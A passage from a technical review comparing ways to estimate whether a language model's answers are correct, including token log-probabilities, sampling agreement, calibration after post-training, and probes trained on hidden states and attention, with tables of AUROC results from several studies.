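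Echo scoring, the widest of the three grades, returns log-probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies, so it can score an answer that the model didn't give. For example, "It's Sydney." has a sequence probability of 0.40 × 0.26 × 0.98, or about 0.10, which someone who sees only the chosen tokens can't calculate. Katz uses this kind of scoring to measure how unlikely each point on a five-point or nine-point rating scale is under the model, and lm-evaluation-harness uses it to pick answers in many benchmarks.

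| Measure | Least exposure needed | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Generated tokens only | 0.27 |
| Length-normalized probability | Generated tokens only | 0.65 |
| Margin at "Canberra" | Top 2 tokens | 0.44 |
| Entropy at "Canberra" | Top k tokens, approximately | 0.75 |
| P(True), normalized | Top k tokens that include "yes" and "no" | 0.90 |
| Probability of "It's Sydney." | Echo scoring | 0.10 |

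An evaluator with echo scoring can also hold the answer fixed and change what comes before it. Zhao and colleagues take an answer's log-probability with the user's request present and subtract its log-probability with the request removed. This discounts values that are likely whatever the user asked for. For example, a tool call that fills in "New York" as the city scores low if the model also gives "New York" a high probability without the request.

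### Changing only the readout

Measuring what probabilities add requires comparing them with the same model's stated confidence. In an early comparison from 2023, Llama 2 70B's answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.738, against 0.548 for its stated confidence. Shrivastava and colleagues found the same pattern in text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, with average AUROCs of 0.717 for answer probabilities and 0.504 for stated confidence. For both models, the probabilities did better on all 12 datasets, but the benefit varied widely. Llama 2's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.868 on business ethics but only 0.546 on abstract algebra, where the model was rarely right.

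These were multiple-choice questions, the easiest case for token probabilities, because the whole answer is one short label with no alternative phrasings. Both models are also obsolete, and neither stated its confidence well. A newer model might lose less when it states its confidence in words.

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared written confidence with log-probabilities using Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The model judged actions by other models' agents, first by writing a confidence from 0 to 100 and then by answering whether the action was correct, with the log-probability of that verdict as the score. The content of the prompt stayed the same. The second method raised AUROC by between 0.09 and 0.18 on five of six datasets. The gain was 0.02 on the other dataset, which was built around missing parameters and where they expected this kind of verdict to fail.

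The result shows how much information a model loses when it writes a number, but not how well Qwen3-32B can judge its own answers, since it was judging other models' work. Reading the verdict from the token the model generated mostly gave similar results to forcing a choice between "yes" and "no", but on xLAM, a set of tool calls, the forced choice performed close to chance.

An evaluator can recover some of the lost information from the written number itself. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a method that starts the confidence with "0." and reads the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. The score is the average

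c = Σ_d P(d) · (d/10 + 0.05)

Suppose that on one question a model gives the digit 9 a probability of 0.95 and 8 a probability of 0.05, and on another it gives 9 a probability of 0.70, 8 a probability of 0.20 and 5 a probability of 0.10. It would most likely write 0.9 both times, but c is 0.945 for the first question and 0.89 for the second. In one test, c had an AUROC of 0.836, and 0.877 after the researchers trained the model to state better-calibrated confidences. The method needs a top-k list long enough to include the digits with appreciable probability.

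### QueRE

Sam and colleagues extend P(True) from one follow-up question to about 50. Their method, QueRE, shows the model its own answer and then asks each question separately, recording the probability of "yes":

z_j = P(yes | question, answer, follow-up question j)

These values go into a logistic regression, along with the model's confidence before it answers and, for questions with fixed options, the probabilities of the options.

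Sam and colleagues wrote some of the follow-up questions themselves, such as "Would you change your answer?", and had GPT-4 generate another 40. Many of these have no obvious connection with correctness, including "Can you create images?" and "Do you have a personality?" They can still help because the classifier only needs a probability that differs consistently between right and wrong answers. Even replacing the questions with unrelated sentences, about rain on a window or a desert ruin, provided some information, though less than the questions did.

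The results on GSM8K and on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, were as follows.

| Benchmark | Model | QueRE | Semantic entropy | Top token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 0.775 | 0.750 | 0.564 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini | 0.732 | 0.555 | 0.546 |
| CodeContests | GPT-3.5 | 0.680 | 0.535 | 0.600 |
| CodeContests | GPT-4o-mini | 0.792 | 0.560 | 0.527 |

QueRE was best in every row, but its score for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K is well below BSDetector's, which was measured with different prompts and grading.

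Sam and colleagues also compared QueRE with a linear predictor that used the model's hidden state at the last token. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 70B.

| Dataset | Task | QueRE | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search queries | 0.953 | 0.712 |
| SQuAD | Questions on a passage | 0.894 | 0.707 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 0.901 | 0.865 |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple choice | 0.964 | 0.948 |
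| HaluEval | Spotting false statements | 0.600 | 0.597 |
| WinoGrande | Resolving pronouns | 0.545 | 0.551 |
| DHate | Spotting hate speech | 0.790 | 1.000 |

QueRE won 12 of 21 comparisons across the three sizes of Llama 3 and seven datasets. It won all six on free-text questions and six of the 15 on questions with fixed options. The perfect score on DHate looks suspicious. The model may have given nearly the same verdict on every item. Predicting its errors would then amount to detecting hate speech, which might be easy from a hidden state.

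The large advantage on free-text questions didn't extend to the closed models. On Natural Questions, QueRE scored 0.676 for GPT-3.5 and 0.678 for GPT-4o-mini, slightly below semantic entropy's 0.706 and 0.688. One follow-up question, "Do you think your answer is correct?", scored 0.669 and 0.678 on its own, so the other questions added almost nothing. The same question scored 0.798 for Llama 3 70B.

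These models all date from 2022 to 2024, and none writes a long reasoning trace before answering. The comparison with hidden states also tested only one simple method for reading them.

### The price of sampling instead

When an API returns no probabilities, the evaluator has to count replies instead. With k replies and a true probability of p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / k)

For p = 0.9 and k = 10, the standard error is 0.095, so estimates of 0.8 and 1.0 are both common. All ten replies will be "yes" about a third of the time. The share of replies also estimates the model's own probability only when sampling at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, "Canberra" in the example would appear 88% of the time instead of 70%.

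Estimating an answer's probability by counting repeated samples works worst when the probability is close to 1. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.999, and each is sampled 100 times. All 100 samples match the answer in 37% of runs for the first and 90% for the second. The counts rank the two answers correctly about 60% of the time, tie 37% of the time, and reverse them otherwise. A standard significance test would detect the difference in fewer than 1% of such comparisons. Each answer would need roughly 540 samples for the expected gap to be twice its standard error. Their log-probabilities, −0.010 and −0.001, distinguish them without repeated sampling.

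Without log-probabilities, an evaluator can't estimate the sequence probability of a long reply by sampling. A particular paragraph might have a probability of one in a billion, so no practical number of samples would produce it twice. Sampling does work for short answers, or for groups of answers with the same meaning, because the evaluator can count how often each one appears.

For QueRE, errors in the counts carry over into the classifier's weights. Sam and colleagues prove that with n labelled questions and k samples per follow-up question, the weights approach their best values at a rate of

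O(1/√n + √n/k)

The first term is the ordinary error of learning from n examples. The second comes from sampling and is the product of the noise in each feature, which shrinks as 1/√k, and the sensitivity of the weights to that noise, which the proof bounds by √(n/k). The second term vanishes only if k grows faster than √n. Ignoring constants, it is no larger than the first only if k is at least n. With 1,000 labelled questions and 50 follow-up questions, that would take 50 million calls just for the training data.

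This is probably far too pessimistic. The √n in the second term comes from assuming that the features vary less, in at least one direction, as the number of questions grows. If their spread stays roughly constant, the second term is closer to 1/k, and k only needs to be about √n, or 32 for 1,000 questions.

In an experiment with GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, replacing the probabilities QueRE uses with sampled estimates lowered its AUROC by less than 0.02. But QueRE scored only 0.589 on this task with the real probabilities, so a loss of 0.02 would be more than a fifth of its advantage over guessing. Sampling each of 50 questions ten times also takes 500 calls per answer instead of 50, although each call needs only one output token.

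### Calibration after post-training

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Post-training often makes the model's probabilities worse estimates of its accuracy because of what each stage rewards.

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct text. Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B on a group of questions where A is right 60% of the time and B is right the other 40%. If the model gives A a probability of 0.7, its average loss is 0.696. Lowering that probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673, so pretraining pushes the model toward the calibrated value. If reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that answers A with probability q has an expected reward of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1.

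*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the pretraining half of this argument to whole answers. It groups strings with the same meaning and adds up their probabilities, as in the sum over wordings of Canberra. The paper proves that a model's confidence in its most likely group is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on that confidence can lower the loss. A base model should come close to perfect calibration if the probabilities of its possible answers are easy to predict from the question alone.

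They tested the idea in more than 650 experiments on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, estimating each group's probability from 50 samples. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, including the smallest ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, because that training also uses cross-entropy. A further version trained on preferences between pairs of answers was much less well calibrated.

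Reasoning training has a similar effect. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially worsened calibration on new kinds of question, but adding a reward for calibrated confidence improved it. Post-training can also make the probabilities depend more on wording. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrases of a question than the base version was.

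The apparent source of an answer can also distort P(True). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when a prompt presents it as their own than when it appears to come from the user. An evaluator should therefore present every answer in the same way.

A poorly calibrated model can still rank its answers well by how likely they are to be correct. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 2 70B ranked its answers only slightly better than the chat version did. But if post-training pushes most probabilities close to 1, the remaining differences are small, such as between 0.99 and 0.999. Log-probabilities record these differences but sampling mostly misses them, so text-only access may lose more information with heavily post-trained models than with base models.

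### After a reasoning trace

A reasoning model's answer comes at the end of a long trace that usually states the answer already. The probability of the final tokens is then conditional on that one trace. The overall probability of an answer a to a question x is an average over all the traces r that the model might have written:

P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

Suppose 60% of a model's traces conclude that Australia's capital is Canberra and 40% that it is Sydney, and that the model then gives the answer it reached with probability 0.99. The answer's log-probability corresponds to 0.99 in both cases, but the overall probability that the model answers Canberra is about 0.60. Estimating that overall probability requires repeated traces, and counting their answers is almost as accurate as averaging their probabilities, so log-probability access barely reduces the number of traces needed.

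Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured the effect in models that answer questions about images. They compared Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, the same model told to reason step by step, and a "Thinking" version trained to reason. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 0 for a random ranking of answers and 1 for a perfect one.

| Dataset | Signal | Direct | Step by step | Thinking |
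|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | Sequence probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| | Agreement, 10 replies | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | Sequence probability | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| | Agreement, 10 replies | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions) | Sequence probability | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| | Agreement, 10 replies | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
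| Oxford-IIIT Pet (pet breeds) | Sequence probability | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| | Agreement, 10 replies | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

On MathVista, accuracy rose from 64% for direct answers to 80% for the Thinking version, but the answer's probability became useless for ranking. Agreement improved on three of the four datasets and got worse on the fourth, pet breeds, where reasoning also didn't raise accuracy.

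P(True) gave mixed results. On MathVista it rose from 0.473 to 0.557 with step-by-step reasoning but was only 0.291 for the Thinking version.

An experiment on OK-VQA supports the explanation that the answer's probability reflects whether it appears in the trace. Welch and colleagues masked every mention of the final answer in step-by-step traces that contained it, then scored the same answer again. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Masking the answer requires both echo scoring and the full trace. It might also damage the working in mathematics, where masking random tokens made the ranking substantially worse.

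The probabilities of the trace's own tokens are another possible signal, since a model may be uncertain while working and certain by the end. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that combines confidence in each step with confidence in the steps before it, because early uncertainty can affect later steps that look confident. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) uses a simpler score, the negative average log-probability of the k likeliest tokens at each position:

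C_i = −(1/k) Σ_j log P_i(j)

The score is high when one token has most of the probability, because the other candidates then have very low log-probabilities. At "Canberra" in the example, with k = 4, the score is 2.45, compared with 1.39 if all four tokens were equally likely. On 30 competition mathematics problems with 4,096 traces each, the average of C_i over a trace tended to be higher for correct traces.

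This average can hide a short stretch of low confidence in a long trace, so some methods use the lowest average over a sliding window instead. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested that score on 16 traces for each of 500 mathematics problems, using one small open model. The score mostly measured length, because a longer trace has more windows and so more chances of a low minimum. Ranking the traces by length alone worked at least as well, and the score carried no information about correctness beyond what length provided. Incorrect traces had more rapid fluctuations in confidence, but the difference was too weak to improve a vote among the traces.

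Mallappa's result comes from one model and one kind of score, so it doesn't rule out better uses of the same data. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) presents a predictor that uses only the full sequence of C_i values, not the question, the text or the answer. But the sequence is as long as the trace, so length could explain part of the predictor's performance too. Measuring length only requires counting tokens, not log-probabilities.

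## Reading correctness from activations

With full access, an evaluator can fit a probe to the activations that produce the log-probabilities. Probes can predict correctness well on questions like those used for training, but their results on other questions vary widely.

### Building a probe

The evaluator asks the model several thousand questions with known answers and labels each reply right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). They then save the activations at one layer and one token of each reply as a vector h. The simplest probe is a logistic regression, the same kind of formula that Pedapati and colleagues fitted to features of the replies:

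p = sigmoid(w·h + b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Fitting finds the weights w and the constant b that minimize

−(1/N) Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ‖w‖²

The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training data. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

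Suppose h has only three entries, (0.8, −1.3, 0.1), and fitting gives w = (1.5, −0.5, 2.0) and b = −0.4. Then w·h + b is 1.65, and p is 0.84. In Llama 3.3 70B, h has 8,192 entries, so the probe has 8,193 numbers to fit.

The evaluator must test the probe on new questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes many activations from each reasoning trace, so it keeps all the activations for a question on the same side of the training-test split. Otherwise a probe could do well by recognizing a trace from its training set. Testing on other datasets is a stricter check, because a probe may have learned which topics in its training set the model tends to get wrong.

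*LUMOS* (2026) removes this shortcut by giving the probe both a right and a wrong answer to every question, so recognizing a hard question doesn't help. However, the right answer may be one the model would never have given, so the test is less like checking a model's own replies.

### Choosing the layer, token and labels

Evaluators usually fit a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on validation data. The choice of layer can matter a lot. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report an AUROC of 0.741 at 20% of a model's depth and 0.898 at 85%. Combining four layers raised AUROC by 0.017 over the best single layer.

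The token at which a probe reads activations determines what information it can use. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses activations read after the question but before the answer. Its probes, trained on trivia questions for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, also worked on other factual datasets and outperformed the models' stated confidence. They did worse in mathematics, with AUROCs of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 on GSM8K.

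Once a model has answered, a probe can read the activations at the answer's last token or their average over all the answer's tokens. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, compared both options for SAPLMA, a hidden-state probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023. Averaging did better in all eight comparisons, by 0.008 to 0.042.

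The choice of correctness labels can matter more than either. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) grades the same answers using word overlap with a reference and using a judge model, GPT-4o mini. For Mistral-7B's answers to Natural Questions, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 with the overlap labels to 0.584 with the judge's. The AUROC of EigenScore, which measures how much the activations vary across repeated replies, fell from 0.873 to 0.669. Human annotators agreed much more with the judge than with the overlap labels. Neither detector was trained, but a probe trained on overlap labels would learn to predict overlap, including any effect of answer length.

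### BEATRICE

Liu, Tang and Tung built a detector called BEATRICE to find out which internal signals predict correctness. Their main test used Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. BEATRICE records four families of signals at each token:

- hidden states at layer 17, which did best on validation data
- token probabilities, summarized by the chosen token's probability and negative log-probability, the entropy, the highest probability and the margin
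- residual-stream contributions, which are the updates that each layer's attention and feed-forward parts add to a running vector, measured by their size and by how much they raise the chosen token's logit
- attention, measured by how much weight each head moves between the passage, question and answer, and how widely it spreads that weight

For each of the 15 combinations of the four families, they trained a small neural network that merges the signals token by token, condenses each part of the text into a vector, and outputs a probability that the answer is right. They then added networks to a final detector one at a time, each time choosing the one that improved validation AUROC most, until the gain fell below 0.0005. This left three networks, all of which use hidden states. The finished detectors have 3 to 4 million parameters, so they're far more flexible than a logistic regression.

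The training data came from 30,000 questions in three multi-hop datasets, which require combining several facts. A larger Qwen model graded each answer with three different prompts, and Liu, Tang and Tung dropped the 2.3% of answers whose three grades differed. People also graded 100 of the remaining answers and agreed with the Qwen model on 98. The researchers tested BEATRICE on new multi-hop questions and, without retraining, on PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, whose questions mostly require a single fact.

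### Answers from memory

In the closed-book test, the model had no passage to read. The AUROCs are below, and the sampling row shows the AUROC of the best sampling method for each dataset.

| Method | Multi-hop | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEATRICE | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Best sampling method, 10 extra replies | 0.805 | 0.906 | 0.802 | 0.921 |
| Hidden-state probe (SAPLMA) | 0.795 | 0.889 | 0.785 | 0.843 |
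| Fine-tuned text classifier | 0.831 | 0.849 | 0.771 | 0.765 |
| Word-frequency text classifier | 0.785 | 0.774 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

BEATRICE beat the best competing detector by a statistically significant margin only on the multi-hop questions. Its leads on PopQA (p = 0.09) and Natural Questions (p = 0.41) had 95% intervals that included zero. On TriviaQA, sampling beat BEATRICE by nearly 0.05, a significant difference. Qwen3.5-9B answers 71% of the TriviaQA questions correctly from memory, so agreement between its replies tracks correctness closely there.

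The text classifiers were given only the question and the answer, but trained on the same labels as BEATRICE. On multi-hop questions, the fine-tuned classifier came within 0.008 of BEATRICE, though Liu, Tang and Tung didn't test whether that gap was significant. An evaluator with text-only access and plenty of labelled answers to similar questions could therefore do almost as well, but the gap was much larger on the other datasets, at 0.043 to 0.109.

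### Answers with a passage

Sampling lost much of its value when the model had passages to read.

| Method | Multi-hop | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEATRICE | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.930 |
| Best sampling method, 10 extra replies | 0.861 | 0.874 | 0.702 | 0.895 |
| Hidden-state probe (SAPLMA) | 0.892 | 0.924 | 0.847 | 0.883 |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | 0.900 | 0.814 | 0.620 | 0.637 |
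| Word-frequency text classifier | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.807 |

BEATRICE beat the best competing detector by 0.025 to 0.048, and the difference was significant on all four datasets. Giving the model a passage probably makes its replies more alike whether or not the passage points to the right answer, so agreement among them is a weaker sign of correctness. On Natural Questions, the passages lowered the model's accuracy from 43% to 33%.

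These passages came with the datasets. When a search system chose the passages instead, BEATRICE reached an AUROC of 0.891 over all six datasets, compared with 0.852 for SAPLMA, although SAPLMA did better on TriviaQA and MuSiQue. The detector for answers with passages also includes a network that reads the closed-book answer, so it needs two passes through the model. Removing that network lowered AUROC by at most 0.006.

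Liu, Tang and Tung used the scores to control a search system. The system accepts the model's answer from memory if the calibrated score is at least 0.6, and otherwise searches and tries again, up to four times. Its answers exactly matched the reference 40.8% of the time on average, compared with 37.0% when the model always searched once, but it generated 3.6 answers per question instead of one.

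### Which tokens carry the signal

Liu, Tang and Tung tested which part of the text BEATRICE relies on by setting the features of one part to zero and retraining BEATRICE. In the closed-book test, removing the answer tokens lowered AUROC by 0.008 to 0.032. Removing the question tokens lowered it by at most 0.004 and slightly raised it on two datasets. They conclude that the signal is concentrated in the answer.

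However, a detector without the answer tokens still scored 0.831 on multi-hop questions and 0.911 on PopQA. Most of the predictive information is therefore also available elsewhere, perhaps because hard questions are easy to recognize. This detector still had some information about the answer, because the question's attention features record how much weight the answer tokens placed on the question. With passages, removing the question lowered the score about as much as removing the answer on PopQA and Natural Questions. The answer tokens still seem to be the best single place to read correctness.

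### Attention without training

HeadEntropy is the untrained attention average that Ostmeier and colleagues compare with a probe. For each head and token, it computes

spread = 1 − Σ_j a_j²

where a_j is the share of attention given to token j. A head that gives one token 0.9 and two others 0.05 each has a spread of 0.185, while one that divides its attention equally among four tokens has a spread of 0.75. The score for an answer is minus the average over all its tokens and heads.

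This formula also measures how much a head's attention would shift if its inputs changed slightly. The theory is that training stabilizes the attention patterns behind facts the model has learned, so diffuse attention suggests an answer with less support in the training data. Ostmeier and colleagues tested this on versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, saved at successive points in its training. On examples the model had just learned, spread fell by only about 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

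The average AUROC was 0.80 to 0.82 for three Qwen3 models that reason before answering, 0.733 for Gemma-4-12B, and 0.536, close to chance, for Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't reason first. Length could explain some of this difference, because attention can spread more widely over a longer text and wrong answers often follow longer traces. The nine baselines did not include length. Ostmeier and colleagues also capped replies at 768 tokens and removed cut-off replies only from the training data, so some test answers may have been wrong because they were incomplete.

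Training a logistic regression on the spread of each head raised the average to 0.867 on the same kind of question, nearly matching a hidden-state probe's 0.868.

### Misleading passages

Attention can show whether a model is relying on a passage, but the passage may be wrong. In BEATRICE, the attention signal favored answers that appeared word for word in the passage, as 45% of the model's wrong answers did on Natural Questions. When the signal changed BEATRICE's verdict on such answers, the change was wrong every time on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and 89% of the time on multi-hop questions.

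In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied misleading passages using six models from 2023 and 2024 with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They had a language model replace every mention of the right answer in a passage with a wrong one. Llama 3 8B answered 71% of TriviaQA questions correctly with no passage and 36% with an altered passage.

Their internal score for a passage combines two measurements:

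Ψ = ECS − λ · PKS

ECS measures how similar the answer's activations are to those of the passage tokens that received the most attention. PKS measures how much the feed-forward layers, which hold much of what a model learned in training, change the model's predicted tokens. The constant λ puts the two on the same scale. Averaged over four models, Ψ was higher for the correct passage than for the altered one on 79% of questions. The models' stated confidence was higher for the correct passage on only about 20%, but this figure counts ties as failures, and models often state the same confidence for both passages. The test also compares two passages for the same question. A search system may have only one passage and no baseline score for comparison.

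Liu, Jain and colleagues also predicted correctness from the first token of the answer, without a passage, and reported an accuracy of about 75%. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a classifier using hidden states reached 76%, but calling every answer right would have reached 70%, and the classifier's AUROC was only 0.647. They got better results from the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to earlier layers to show what tokens they would predict. Logit lens features, such as the entropy at each layer, had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA. For Llama 3 8B, however, the logit lens score of 0.790 was barely higher than the 0.783 for stated confidence.

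### Probes on new data

Whether a probe works on a new dataset depends on how much the questions change. Sam and colleagues' hidden-state predictor fell to chance when moved between two question-answering datasets. When Ostmeier and colleagues moved probes between trivia, medicine, fact-checking and mathematics, AUROC fell by an average of 0.299 for hidden states and 0.131 for HeadEntropy. Their main text gives the hidden-state probe's AUROC on new datasets as 0.739, but an appendix gives 0.62, which fits better with a drop of 0.299 from 0.868. On new datasets, the trained version of HeadEntropy did no better than the plain average.

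SAPLMA generalized much better in the BEATRICE experiments, with closed-book AUROCs of 0.785 to 0.889 on datasets it wasn't trained on. Its training set had 30,000 labelled answers, and every dataset consisted of factual questions with short answers. BEATRICE has no published test on mathematics or code, where the same probes might fail.

Combining signals helped a little on new data. BEATRICE scored higher than a network that used only hidden states on the three new datasets, by 0.007 to 0.021 without passages and by 0.006 to 0.019 with them. The gains were significant on Natural Questions and TriviaQA but not on PopQA. The other signals were right in a third to a half of the cases where the hidden-state network was wrong, but a detector can use this only if it can predict which signal will be right. Hidden states were especially useful on new questions. Removing them from BEATRICE lowered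 its score by 0.007 on closed-book multi-hop questions and by 0.060 on Natural Questions.

Liu, Tang and Tung repeated the whole procedure with Gemma 4 E4B, a smaller model from Google. BEATRICE came first in five of eight comparisons, and methods using a single kind of signal won the other three by up to 0.014. Sampling methods did badly because the model often repeated the same refusal or wrong answer, and one scored 0.199 on closed-book multi-hop questions. The graders counted refusals as wrong, and anyone can spot a refusal in the text, so some of the internal methods' success on Gemma may not require full access.

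Some published results for probes reflect flaws in the datasets. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors on six datasets, four of which put both the correct and the false answer in the prompt. On HaluEval, one of those four, a score based only on word similarity between the two answers had an AUROC of 0.98. A probe that does equally well on HaluEval may only be detecting differences in wording.

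On HaluBench, which doesn't have this flaw, SAPLMA reached 0.911 and a probe using changes between layers reached 0.915, while methods that don't use labels were close to chance. No method did better than chance on RAGTruth, where scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.57. But RAGTruth tests whether a response is faithful to its source passages, not whether it is correct. Both datasets come with fixed labels, so the models were apparently given existing responses rather than generating their own.

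### Reasoning models

BEATRICE's prompt told the model to answer without any reasoning, so its results don't show how well it would work after a long trace.

Reasoning makes it harder to predict success from the question alone. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on gpt-oss-20b's activations from before it began its reply to predict whether the most common of five answers to a mathematics question would be right.

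| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Linear probe AUROC | Non-linear probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

With high effort, a small neural network recovered much of the loss, so some of the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't use. But on a different set of mathematics questions, where the target was the share of five replies that were right, the neural network did worse than the linear probe.

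A probe can read a model's activations while the model writes its reasoning, as well as after the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this on a reasoning model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens, before the model had stated an answer, a hidden-state probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. A classifier using the visible words reached 0.641. The test included only 45 wrong answers, and the 95% interval for the difference in AUROC ran from 0.03 to 0.21.

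*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) gets more labels from each reasoning trace by dividing it into sections that each contain a provisional answer. It has a judge model mark each answer correct or incorrect, then trains a probe on the activations at the last token of each section. Labels for the final answer alone don't show where the reasoning failed, so *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also trains probes to predict how often the model would reach the right answer if it restarted from a given step. Collecting these labels requires generating many continuations, but running the trained probe doesn't.

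Evidence from large reasoning models is limited. HeadEntropy had an average AUROC of 0.80 on Qwen3-32B without training. Hussain and Kantarcioglu included a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but not R1 itself, which is roughly ten times as large. None of these experiments establishes how well probes work on the largest open-weight reasoning models.

### Costs

A trained probe takes very little computation. HeadEntropy adds less than 1% to the computation needed to generate an answer, and SAPLMA took 111 milliseconds per answer in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests. The sampling methods that Liu, Tang and Tung compared need ten extra replies per question, which adds the most computation for reasoning models because their replies are long.

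Probes need more computation before they can be used. BEATRICE's closed-book training set took 30,000 answers, each graded with three calls, for a total of 120,000 calls. Sampling ten extra replies per question would reach that total after 12,000 questions. This comparison is rough because the grading calls used a larger model but produced only one word each. HeadEntropy's trained version did about as well with a fifth of its training data, so a probe may need fewer than 30,000 labels.

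The evaluator also needs the weights, hardware to run them, and software that exposes activations. A new model requires new labels and a new probe, as it did when Liu, Tang and Tung moved from Qwen to Gemma. The evaluator can use a sampling method on a new model immediately, although on Gemma its scores would have been badly misleading.

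## Whether a model's internals say more than an outsider can infer

A probe that predicts errors well may be using activations that reflect something specific to the model, such as a failed attempt to recall a fact. It may also be using activations that encode how hard the question is, which another capable model could judge without seeing them. Privileged knowledge is information about a model's correctness that its own internal states contain and no outside model can recover. When a provider withholds the weights, an evaluator loses less if the model has little privileged knowledge.

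### Question difficulty as a confound

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), linear probes on a model's activations predicted human difficulty ratings of competition mathematics problems with a correlation of up to 0.88. Lugoloobi and colleagues used activations from before the model's answer to predict how hard people find a question, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, and how often the model gets it right, with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64.

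*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tests how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct. It uses 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight reasoning model, to 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut ignored the solution itself and scored it by the share of R1's other attempts at the same problem that were right. This score had an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. Bulut compares this with published probe results ranging from 0.79 to 0.95.

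A high AUROC can come from difficulty because it mixes two kinds of comparison:

AUROC = λ · A_within + (1 − λ) · A_between

A_within is the AUROC over pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, A_between is the AUROC over such pairs from different questions, and λ is the share of pairs that come from the same question. A score that depends only on the question is the same for both answers in a same-question pair, so its A_within is 0.5. If an experiment collects only one answer per question, λ is zero, and the AUROC can't show whether a probe detects anything about the particular attempt.

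Bulut rebuilt one such probe using public data that contains 256 solutions to each of 128 problems, all from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Four tokens into the solution, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across all problems. But when Bulut compared only solutions to the same problem, on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions, the AUROC was 0.496. It stayed at chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. A second probe, trained with the differences between problems removed, reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. The signal within problems came mostly from three problems, and in two of those the wrong solutions were much shorter than the right ones.

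*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends a different check. The evaluator trains a classifier on features of the question's text, such as its length, topic and keywords, and credits the probe only with what it adds to that classifier. Most probing studies omit this check, according to the paper.

Comparing answers to the same question can be too strict a test of how much closed access limits prediction. A model that never learned a fact may fail on that question every time. The comparison would miss this gap in the model's knowledge, even though another model might have no way to guess that it exists. Finding this kind of privileged knowledge requires comparing a model with other models.

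### Models predicting each other's errors

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. One version of the predictor read only the question, and the other also read the response. These are the AUROCs.

| Predictor | Model predicted | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
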